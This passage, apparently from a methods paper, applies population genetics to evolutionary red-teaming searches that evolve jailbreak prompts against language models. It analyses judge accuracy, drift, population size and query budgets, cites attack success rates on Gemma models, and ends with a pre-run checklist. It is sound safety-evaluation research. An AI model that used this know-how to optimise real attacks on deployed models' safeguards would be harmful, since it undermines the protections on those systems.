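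Feder and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 and found that the test had substantial power when N·s was above 10. It lost power under very strong selection because the favoured variant took over before enough samples had been collected. With few individuals per sample, the test raised fewer false alarms than its p-values implied. An older test based on likelihood ratios rejected neutrality up to 50 times too often at strict thresholds.

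A typical red-teaming population is far smaller. For a family near half of the population, the expected value of t is roughly ½·s·√(N·T), where T is the number of generations. Detecting selection in about 80% of cases requires an expected t of about 2.8, or more if there are few time points. With N = 30 and ten generations, s would have to be about 0.32. The earlier example of two prompts with p = 0.10 and p = 0.20, under a judge with J = 0.70, has an s of 0.07, so a non-significant result from a run this small is weak evidence against selection. With N = 300 and 30 generations, an s of 0.06 would be enough.

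#### Choosing which family to test

Testing the family that took over for selection is misleading if we choose it after the fact, because any family that ends at 100% must have grown, whatever the reason. Neutral families that eventually take over grow on average as if they had an advantage of s = 1/(N·x), where N is the population size and x is the family's current share. For a family with 20% of a population of 30, that is 0.17. Feder and colleagues also mention this kind of bias. We can avoid it by choosing families early in the run, before their fate is known, or by comparing the winner with the winners of neutral controls.

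Pooling several runs is better still. Feder and colleagues pooled at least three replicate contests between each evolved yeast population and a reference strain. The test detected an advantage in every population whose regular bottlenecks left about 10,000 cells or more, but in only about 34% of those with bottlenecks of about 1,000. In red-teaming, several runs could start from the same prompts, and the test could pool the changes in one family's share across runs. With N = 30 and ten generations per run, pooling ten runs would lower the smallest detectable advantage from about 0.32 to 0.10. Most single families start with a very small share, so it helps to group the starting prompts, for example by topic.

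The test also assumes that the competition around a family stays roughly the same. A good family may shrink because a better one is growing, which biologists call clonal interference. Feder and colleagues reanalysed a virus experiment in which most mutations were probably beneficial, but only one gave a significant result. They attribute this to very small samples and clonal interference. A changing population size, as in *ToxSearch*, is also a problem because it makes the variance of the changes inconsistent. Like the other tests based on scores and offspring, this one can't distinguish real quality from an inherited judge error.

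### Differences between seeds

If drift dominates, repeated runs with different random seeds should end in different places. Mitra's Gemma study ran three seeds for each model, and some results varied widely. The attack success rate for copyright requests against Gemma 4 was 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. For cybercrime requests against Gemma 2, it was 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0%. Mitra attributes this variation to "sensitivity to the evolutionary trajectory".

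The copyright figures match 1, 25 and 1 successes in 36 cells, the number of combinations of strategy and encoding in one category. If cells succeeded independently with the same probability in every run, differences this large would practically never occur, so the 25 successes are probably related. The run with 25 may have found a copyright request that Gemma 4 tends to answer and copied it into many cells. That would be a lucky discovery followed by effective selection, rather than drift throughout. Parent links would show whether the 25 entries had a common ancestor.

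The judge could also be responsible. A larger model re-examined 52 responses and agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful labels, including 5 of the 10 for copyright. The two judges' agreement on harm was κ = 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This probably understates the judge's reliability, because all 52 responses came from high-scoring attacks. When one judge has labelled nearly everything harmful, chance agreement is already high and κ tends to be low. Still, if the judge wrongly labels one type of copyright response harmful, a run that happens to find that type could fill many cells with false successes.

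Random sampling by the target is a less likely explanation, because Mitra ran the Gemma models at a temperature of 0, so the same prompt should nearly always produce the same response. The differences between runs must come mainly from which prompts each run reached and kept.

Similar results across seeds don't prove selection. Gemma 3's overall ASR was between 32.9% and 35.2% in all three runs, but a shared judge error or a mutation operator that always steers towards the same texts could also make runs agree. The spread between seeds is informative mainly when we compare it with the spread between neutral controls.

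Ancestry gives a sharper comparison if every run starts with the same prompts. With 30 starting prompts and no selection, two prompts from different runs have a 1/30 (3.3%) chance of descending from the same starting prompt, however long the runs last. Two prompts from the same run have about a 64% chance after 30 generations of random breeding, so shared ancestry within a run is not evidence of selection. If prompts from different runs share a starting prompt much more often than 3.3% of the time, the same families have consistently scored higher.

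We can get a p-value by shuffling the starting prompts' labels separately within each run and recalculating the match rate. Each run has to score the starting prompts independently, because if all the runs reused one lucky score, the same prompt would get a head start in every run. This test would also help interpret the 34 high-scoring relatives that Shelar and Desell traced to one starting prompt. If they came from many runs, the scores probably favoured that prompt's family consistently, but if they came from one or two, luck alone could explain them.

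### The shape of the family tree

Biologists also look for selection in the shape of a family tree. One common measure is the Colless index, which *Tree balance in phylogenetic models* (Kersting, Wicke and Fischer, 2024) defines for trees that split in two at each branching. The index is the sum, over all splits, of the difference between the numbers of present-day members on the two sides. A tree of four members that splits evenly has an index of 0. If one member branches off at a time, the index is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

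The usual null hypothesis for tree shape is the Yule model, in which every current branch is equally likely to split next. Under pure drift, the lineage trees of small samples from a large population have the same distribution of shapes as Yule trees. The complete tree of a small population may not, because one parent often has three or more surviving offspring.

Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, tested measures of phylogenetic structure in simulated populations of 32,768. They compared tournaments of one, which choose parents at random, with tournaments of two and four. The trees differed clearly, but a version of the Colless index that allows for splits into more than two branches was highest with tournaments of two. A low value could therefore mean either no selection or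 strong selection.

Two other measures did better. Mean evolutionary distinctiveness, which reflects how isolated each member is on the tree, and the total distance between all pairs of members were both higher under random choice and lower under strong selection. But dividing the population into 1,024 islands with little migration also raised both measures, even though selection within each island was unchanged. Species or archive cells in a red-teaming run could have a similar effect. In a second, more complex simulation, Moreno and colleagues found no significant effect of strong selection on any of their four measures.

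Their experiment varied how strongly the algorithm acted on scores that were always exact, so it doesn't show that tree shape can reveal a noisy judge, especially in a population of 30. The trees in GPTFUZZER also suggest that a lopsided shape is an unreliable sign of success. Random choice gave a fairly balanced tree and an attack success rate of 37%. One score-based rule gave an extremely lopsided tree and a rate of 55%, but the full system reached 60% with a tree between those extremes.

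Testing many measures of tree shape also raises the risk of a false alarm. Kersting and colleagues count at least 30 indices of tree balance, and testing 30 independent indices at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 79% of the time. Real indices are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the analyst should still choose one index in advance. Software from Kersting and colleagues can help by using simulations to find which index best separates two given models. A tree shape that differs from those of neutral controls is best treated as a reason to look more closely.

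### Reading the results together

The table lists the patterns to expect when one process dominates. "Control" means a set of neutral controls, and the last column uses human labels of fresh responses.

| Process | Parents' fresh scores | Final judge scores | Families and texts | Human-labelled success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective selection | Above average | Above control | Runs tend to favour the same families | Above control |
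| Drift | Average | Same as control | Different families win in different runs | Same as control |
| Stasis | About average | Little change during the run | Few replacements, and early entries remain | Little change during the run |
| Mutation bias | Average | Same as control, but both may move away from the starting level | Different families win, but their texts become alike | Same as control |
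| Misdirected selection | Above average | Above control | Runs tend to favour the same families | No better than control, or worse |

Stasis is the easiest to recognise, because new prompts almost never replace old ones in the log. To separate mutation bias from drift, we can repeatedly rewrite several different starting prompts without selection, as Gurkan and colleagues did with programs. If the chains arrive at similar texts, the mutation operator caused the convergence, since chains with no competition between prompts have no genetic drift.

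Effective and misdirected selection differ only in the last column. A second automated judge may help tell them apart, but it can share the first one's weaknesses, so human labels are needed. Distinguishing a true success rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 labelled responses from the real runs and 200 from the controls. The annotators shouldn't know which group a response came from, and the sample should include both responses the judge flagged and responses it rated harmless.

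A run can also move from one row to another. For example, it can go from effective selection to drift once the remaining prompts differ too little for the judge to rank them. Comparing only the first and last generations would then show effective selection, even if the scores had stopped guiding the search halfway through.

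## What judge accuracy, target strictness and population size a run needs

The product Ne·J·Δp compares selection with drift in a search that chooses parents by tournaments of two, using one yes/no verdict per prompt. J depends on the judge, Δp mostly on how strict the target is, and Ne on the number of prompts and the selection rule. Anyone planning a run can fix two of these and work out what the third has to be. (As before, the calculations are not taken from the literature unless a source is named.)

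### A planning rule

When Ne·J·Δp = 1, or equivalently Ne = 1/(JΔp), selection is only as strong as drift. If half the prompts belong to the better type, that type then eventually takes over in only 73% of runs. It takes over in 95% of runs when the product is 3 and 99% when it is 5, so a safe Ne is three to five times the minimum of 1/(JΔp).

The number of generations is a separate constraint. Even without drift, the better type needs about 2.2/(JΔp) generations to grow from 50% to 90% of the population. The last column estimates the total queries by multiplying this number by the safe Ne, assuming one query per prompt. The estimate is slightly too low because the actual number of prompts in the population usually has to be larger than Ne.

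| J | Δp | Ne where selection equals drift | Ne with a fivefold margin | Generations to go from 50% to 90% | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 63 | 27 | 1,700 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50 | 250 | 110 | 27,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 125 | 625 | 275 | 170,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 500 | 2,500 | 1,100 | 2.7 million |

The total number of queries grows with the inverse square of JΔp. If the judge's J falls to a quarter, the run needs 16 times as many queries, and if a stricter target cuts Δp to a tenth, it needs 100 times as many.

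Published red-teaming systems commonly use populations of 30 to 50. In tournaments of two with about a quarter of responses flagged, Ne is 0.84 times the population size, or 25 to 42. In the first row of the table, Ne·J·Δp is then between 2 and 3.4, so selection is stronger than drift, but by less than the fivefold margin. In the other three rows the product is below 1. With J = 0.8, the product reaches 5 at a Δp of about 0.25 for a population of 30 and about 0.15 for a population of 50.

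These figures assume that both competing types are already common. With s = 0.08, about 85% of improvements that first appear in a single prompt are lost, so the mutation operator has to produce similar ones several times before one is likely to spread.

JΔp can be estimated before the run without any human labels, because it is the difference between two prompts' flag rates. A pilot could draw 20 responses from each of 50 starting prompts and check whether the flag rates vary more than chance would explain. That takes 1,000 queries, and at an average flag rate of 25% it would still miss a true spread in flag rates with a standard deviation below about 0.06. Without human labels, the pilot also can't show whether the differences reflect real harm or judge errors that vary between prompts.

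### Spending 2,000 queries

Shelar and Desell ended each run after 2,000 prompts, with one response to each. Runs with species typically took 18 to 22 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, so a larger budget would add substantial GPU time. Would the same 2,000 queries be more useful if the search scored fewer prompts several times each?

Let k be the number of responses per prompt and q the average flag rate. The difference between two prompts' average scores then has a standard deviation of about √(2q(1 − q)/k). For small differences in flag rate, the selection coefficient in a tournament of two is roughly

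s ≈ JΔp·√(k / (πq(1 − q)))

The formula is meant for larger k because it ignores ties, which are frequent when k is 1 and make s equal to JΔp. For the earlier pair of prompts with p = 0.10 and p = 0.20 and a judge with J = 0.70, q is 0.255. With five responses, the formula gives s = 0.20, close to the exact value of 0.19.

Each row of the table divides 2,000 queries differently. Every run starts with half the population at p = 0.10 and half at p = 0.20. The last column shows the approximate share of better prompts at the end, averaged over many runs and including the effect of drift.

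| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Generations | s | Ne·s | Final share of better prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.07 | 5.9 | 78% |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 76% |
| 5 | 50 | 8 | 0.19 | 7.4 | 81% |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 91% |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 81% |
| 20 | 50 | 2 | 0.39 | 14.5 | 69% |

With 50 prompts, going from one response per prompt to five raises s by a factor of 2.7 but cuts the run from 40 generations to eight. The population ends up with fewer good prompts, even though each choice of parent is more reliable. With 20 responses per prompt, the run lasts only two generations. Extra responses help in this example only if the population also shrinks.

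This is because s grows with √k, so the population and the number of generations can each shrink by a factor of √k while the ratio of selection to drift and the total number of queries stay the same. The small advantage of five responses (91% against 87%) comes mainly from having fewer ties.

The calculation leaves out that a run with five responses per prompt tries only 400 prompts instead of 2,000. If progress depends on rare, large improvements, trying more prompts may help more than scoring them reliably, since very few responses are enough to recognise a prompt that succeeds far more often than its rivals. If the remaining differences are small, two to five responses per prompt and a smaller population look reasonable.

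### What runtime theory proves

Runtime analysis proves how long a search algorithm takes to find the best solution to a simple problem. Many of its results concern OneMax, where the score is the number of ones in a string of n bits, and LeadingOnes, where the score counts only the ones before the first zero. The usual model of noise flips one or more bits before the algorithm measures the score.

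Sudholt found that on LeadingOnes, producing more offspring per step offsets noise roughly in proportion. The upper bound on the running time grows exponentially with the noise rate, but the exponent is divided by the number of offspring. In experiments with 100 bits, an algorithm with one offspring per step failed in nearly all runs once noise affected one evaluation in 64. With eight offspring it remained efficient when noise affected a quarter of evaluations, and with 16 it tolerated noise in half of them.

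In *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024) proved that on OneMax with strings of n bits, a number of offspring proportional to log n lets the algorithm tolerate noise in a constant fraction of evaluations. Its running time is then of the same order as without noise. The closest earlier result required more than n offspring. The constant factor still matters in practice. Their experiments with heavy noise used 14 ln n offspring, which is 59 for a string of only 64 bits.

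These formulas don't give a population size for red-teaming, because a prompt has no obvious n and the proofs assume milder noise. On OneMax, a typical error is about as large as the smallest true difference in score, whereas a single verdict in the prompt example has a standard deviation six times the true gap. Both algorithms also benefit from copying, because with standard settings about 37% of offspring are identical to their parent. A red-teaming system could imitate this by adding unchanged copies of its best prompts to each generation and drawing fresh responses to them.

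*Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) studies a model without bit strings that looks more like prompt rewriting. At each step, a random member of the population produces an offspring whose true quality is its parent's plus a random change that is negative on average. The algorithm has access only to noisy scores, and it removes the member with the lowest one.

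Lengler and Ravi proved, up to a small factor, that progress per evaluation without noise falls as (log μ)/μ, where μ is the population size, so the best population is a single candidate. In their simulations with noise, progress in small populations fell by several orders of magnitude, and the best population size rose with the noise level. They have not proved the noisy case, and they note that the optimum in these simulations could be a temporary effect. The simulations were also much harsher than *ToxSearch*, with the average offspring five standard deviations worse than its parent instead of roughly one.

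A large population therefore helps protect a search against noise, but a search with accurate scores spends extra evaluations on protection it doesn't need. Fackeldey and Schütte (2026), in *Closed-Loop Generative Selection*, reach a similar conclusion for systems that propose candidate drug molecules and retrain on the best ones. In a noise-free test on OneMax, proposing one candidate at a time took 240 evaluations on average, compared with 338 for batches of 32. Larger batches still save time if the evaluations can run in parallel, since the number of rounds fell from 236 to 11.

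Noise can also help. Sudholt also analysed a problem with many local peaks, on which a simple hill climber gets stuck forever. A small amount of noise occasionally makes the climber accept a slightly worse solution, which lets it cross to the next peak. A red-teaming search may benefit from some randomness for the same reason, though we can't tell from the proof how much.

### How many responses, and for which prompts

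Liu and colleagues showed that the best number of repeated measurements on noisy OneMax increases with the length of the string. Their model suggests that this is because most changes make a nearly correct string worse. When 99 of 100 bits are correct, 99 of the 100 possible one-bit changes make the string worse, so an algorithm that wrongly accepts just 2% of them moves backwards about twice as often as forwards. Red-teaming searches probably face the same problem, because as a prompt improves, a larger share of its possible rewrites make it worse.

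They also found that averaging a candidate's old measurements with its new ones makes selection more reliable without extra queries. In the earlier example with four new measurements of each candidate, this raises the chance of accepting an improvement from 92% to 96% if the current candidate also has 12 old measurements.

Giving every prompt the same number of responses is wasteful because most prompts are clearly not contenders. Fackeldey and Schütte compared three strategies on a noisy 30-bit OneMax problem, where the target was a string with at least 28 ones. The first strategy scored each string once and stopped when a score reached the target. The second scored every string eight times. The third scored each string twice, then kept rescoring the current best, up to 60 times, whenever its average reached the target. Each cell gives the average number of evaluations and the share of 150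 runs that returned a string that actually had at least 28 ones.

| Standard deviation of the noise | One score | Eight scores | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107, 46% | 1,037, 100% | 273, 100% |
| 2 | 105, 4% | 1,210, 100% | 371, 96% |
| 3 | 102, 0% | 1,558, 99% | 594, 72% |

The adaptive strategy saved well over half of the evaluations, but under the heaviest noise it needed a higher limit on rescoring. *A Confidence-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Noisy Optimization with Joint Chance Constraints* (2026) uses the same idea in a two-phase scheme that gives extra evaluations to candidates whose quality is still uncertain.

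Confirming a small difference still takes many repeats. Under a bound from Fackeldey and Schütte, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. For yes/no verdicts, the bound implies that about 380 responses are enough to establish with 95% confidence that a prompt's flag rate is above a threshold when the true rate is 0.07 above it, and about 15 are enough when the true rate is 0.35 above it. Retesting is therefore most useful for confirming large improvements.

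Experiments also support the earlier argument against rescoring, which assumes that mutation changes true quality more than noise changes the score. Antipov and Doerr tested it on LeadingOnes with 512 bits and heavy noise. The algorithm that never rescored its current solution found the optimum in all 128 runs, while the one that always rescored averaged less than a tenth of the best possible score.

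These savings assume that errors cancel out on average. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2017), in *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes*, show that averaging helps if the better solution has the higher expected score, but makes the wrong choice more likely if the worse one does. In the earlier example where the judge flags the worse prompt slightly more often (31% against 29%), the better prompt's share of wins falls from 49% with one response each to 38% with 100 and 16% with 1,000.

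### Restarting before drift takes over

The planning rule needs a value for JΔp, which is often unknown. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) proposes a scheme that doesn't require it. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms keep a probability for each bit instead of a population, and shift these probabilities towards the better of the solutions they sample. In the simplest version, each shift has size 1/μ, where μ plays the role of population size. If a bit has no effect on the score, its probability wanders at random and reaches one end of its range after at most about 4μ² steps on average.

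The smart-restart scheme ends a run with population size μ after bμ² evaluations, before drift has had much time to act, then doubles μ and restarts. Setting b to 1/ln n worked well in both theory and experiments. In several standard cases, the scheme provably takes about as long, up to a constant factor, as the same algorithm with the best population size chosen in advance.

Zheng and Doerr give two reasons for ending runs on a schedule rather than adjusting μ during a run. It is hard to tell mid-run whether the scores or unlucky samples caused a change, and there is no obvious way to repair the damage from drift. An older scheme restarted with a larger population only once all candidates were identical, which wastes many evaluations after the damage has occurred.

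Starting with a small population also helps avoid using one much larger than the search needs. In an earlier version of this work, *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Parameter-less Compact Genetic Algorithm*, Doerr and Zheng (2021) tested population sizes that a previous proof had recommended for noisy OneMax. These were about 1,000 times larger than necessary and slowed the search by a similar factor.

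Drift theory gives a rough equivalent for prompts. In a population of N, chance removes most of the variation within about N to 2N generations, and each generation takes N queries, so drift again acts on a scale of N² queries. A run could stop after N/2 generations, when drift alone would leave about 60% of the original variation if Ne equals N. A limit of 2,000 queries allows 16 prompts for eight generations (128 queries), 32 prompts for 16 generations (512 queries), and 64 prompts for 21 of their planned 32 generations.

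The first two runs use about a third of the budget, which is wasted if the search needs the largest population. Each restart also has to begin from the original prompts, because starting from the last run's few best prompts would lower Ne. No study appears to have tested the scheme on prompts.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Effect on inherited judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
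| Better judge | Raises J | Labelled data and dearer judge calls | Helps if the new judge doesn't share the error |
| Graded scores | Fewer ties | Little | None |
| More fresh responses | Raises s | More target queries | Selects the error more reliably |
| Larger population | Raises Ne | More target queries | Selects the error more reliably |
| Weaker selection | Raises Ne, lowers s | More generations | Slows its spread |
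| Human-labelled subset | Measures J | Annotators' time | Can reveal it |
| Less strict practice target | Raises Δp | A second test on the real target | None |

**Improving the judge** is often the best way to reduce the number of target queries, which is inversely proportional to the square of J. Raising J from 0.5 to 0.7 about halves the number of queries. One way to raise J is to take a majority vote of several judges. If three judges each have a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.15 and err independently, the vote raises J from 0.70 to 0.88. This reduces the number of target queries by 37% but triples the number of judge calls per response.

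If the judges make the same mistakes, however, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge, and you can't detect this from how often they agree. *AutoRISE* uses a majority vote of three models from different companies. Each pair agreed on 90% to 95% of responses, which the paper takes as evidence that the models contribute independent perspectives. Two judges that are each 95% accurate and err independently would agree about 90% of the time, but so could two less accurate judges that share most of their errors. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels.

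Graded scores take almost no extra work to use if the judge already produces them, but they help only if they carry information about true quality. A simple test is to score two fresh responses to each of about 100 prompts and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation near zero means the extra levels mostly add noise. A positive correlation suggests they do carry that information, but it could also come from an inherited judge error.

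Weaker selection gives a modest gain when scores are noisy. Choosing parents at random from the top half of 30 prompts instead of the top third raises Ne from 10 to 15, but lowers the parents' average lead over the population from about 1.1 to 0.8 standard deviations. The product Ne·s rises by only about 10%, while progress per generation falls by 27%. The best selection strength depends on how noisy the scores are compared with the effect of rewriting.

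**A human-labelled subset** doesn't improve the search by itself, but the other remedies depend on it. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the estimate of a J near 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.10. On a strict target, finding 100 harmful responses by random sampling is impractical, since a 1% success rate would require labelling about 10,000 responses. Labelling a larger share of the flagged responses than of the others takes less work, and weighting the results corrects for the imbalance. Some labels should come from late generations, because inherited errors accumulate and J may have fallen by then.

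Final labels should also come from fresh responses collected after the search has ended. *REPRO* notes that the Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for a success rate, assumes a fixed number of independent trials with the same chance of success. But the system keeps optimising each attack until its judge accepts it, and the interval can't account for successes collected this way.

**A less strict practice target** can make a much larger difference than a better judge. Suppose two prompts succeed 0.1% and 0.3% of the time on the real target, but 10% and 20% of the time on a more permissive model. With J = 0.7, the Ne at which selection equals drift falls from about 700 to 14. But success on the permissive model may not predict success on the real target. A prompt may exploit a weakness that the real target doesn't have, and the judge may be less accurate on the real target's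 responses. An earlier or less guarded version of the real target is probably a better choice than an unrelated model.

The last step is to test the evolved prompts on the real target. Sampling 20 responses to each of 50 prompts takes 1,000 queries. A prompt that succeeds 10% of the time on the real target has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. One that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 18% chance, so a check of this size can confirm strong attacks but not rule out weak ones.

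Remedies that only reduce noise do not work against inherited judge error. If labels reveal such an error, the judge has to be corrected or replaced before any budget goes to a larger run.

### Before the run

1. Run a small pilot on the real target. Label about 200 responses and calculate J, separately for the main topics if there are enough labels.
2. Draw several responses from each starting prompt. If the flag rates don't vary more than chance would explain, consider a practice target or a more informative score.
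3. Decide on the smallest Δp that the search should be able to exploit. Check that Ne·J·Δp is at least 3, and preferably 5, and that the run has about 2.2/(JΔp) generations.
4. If the budget is too small for that, improve the judge or raise Δp before adding prompts or responses.
5. Fix the version of the judge, the rule for breaking ties, the rule for replacing prompts and the point at which the run will stop.
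6. Set aside queries for neutral controls, repeated runs and fresh responses to the final prompts.
7. Arrange for people to label some of those final responses without knowing which run produced them.
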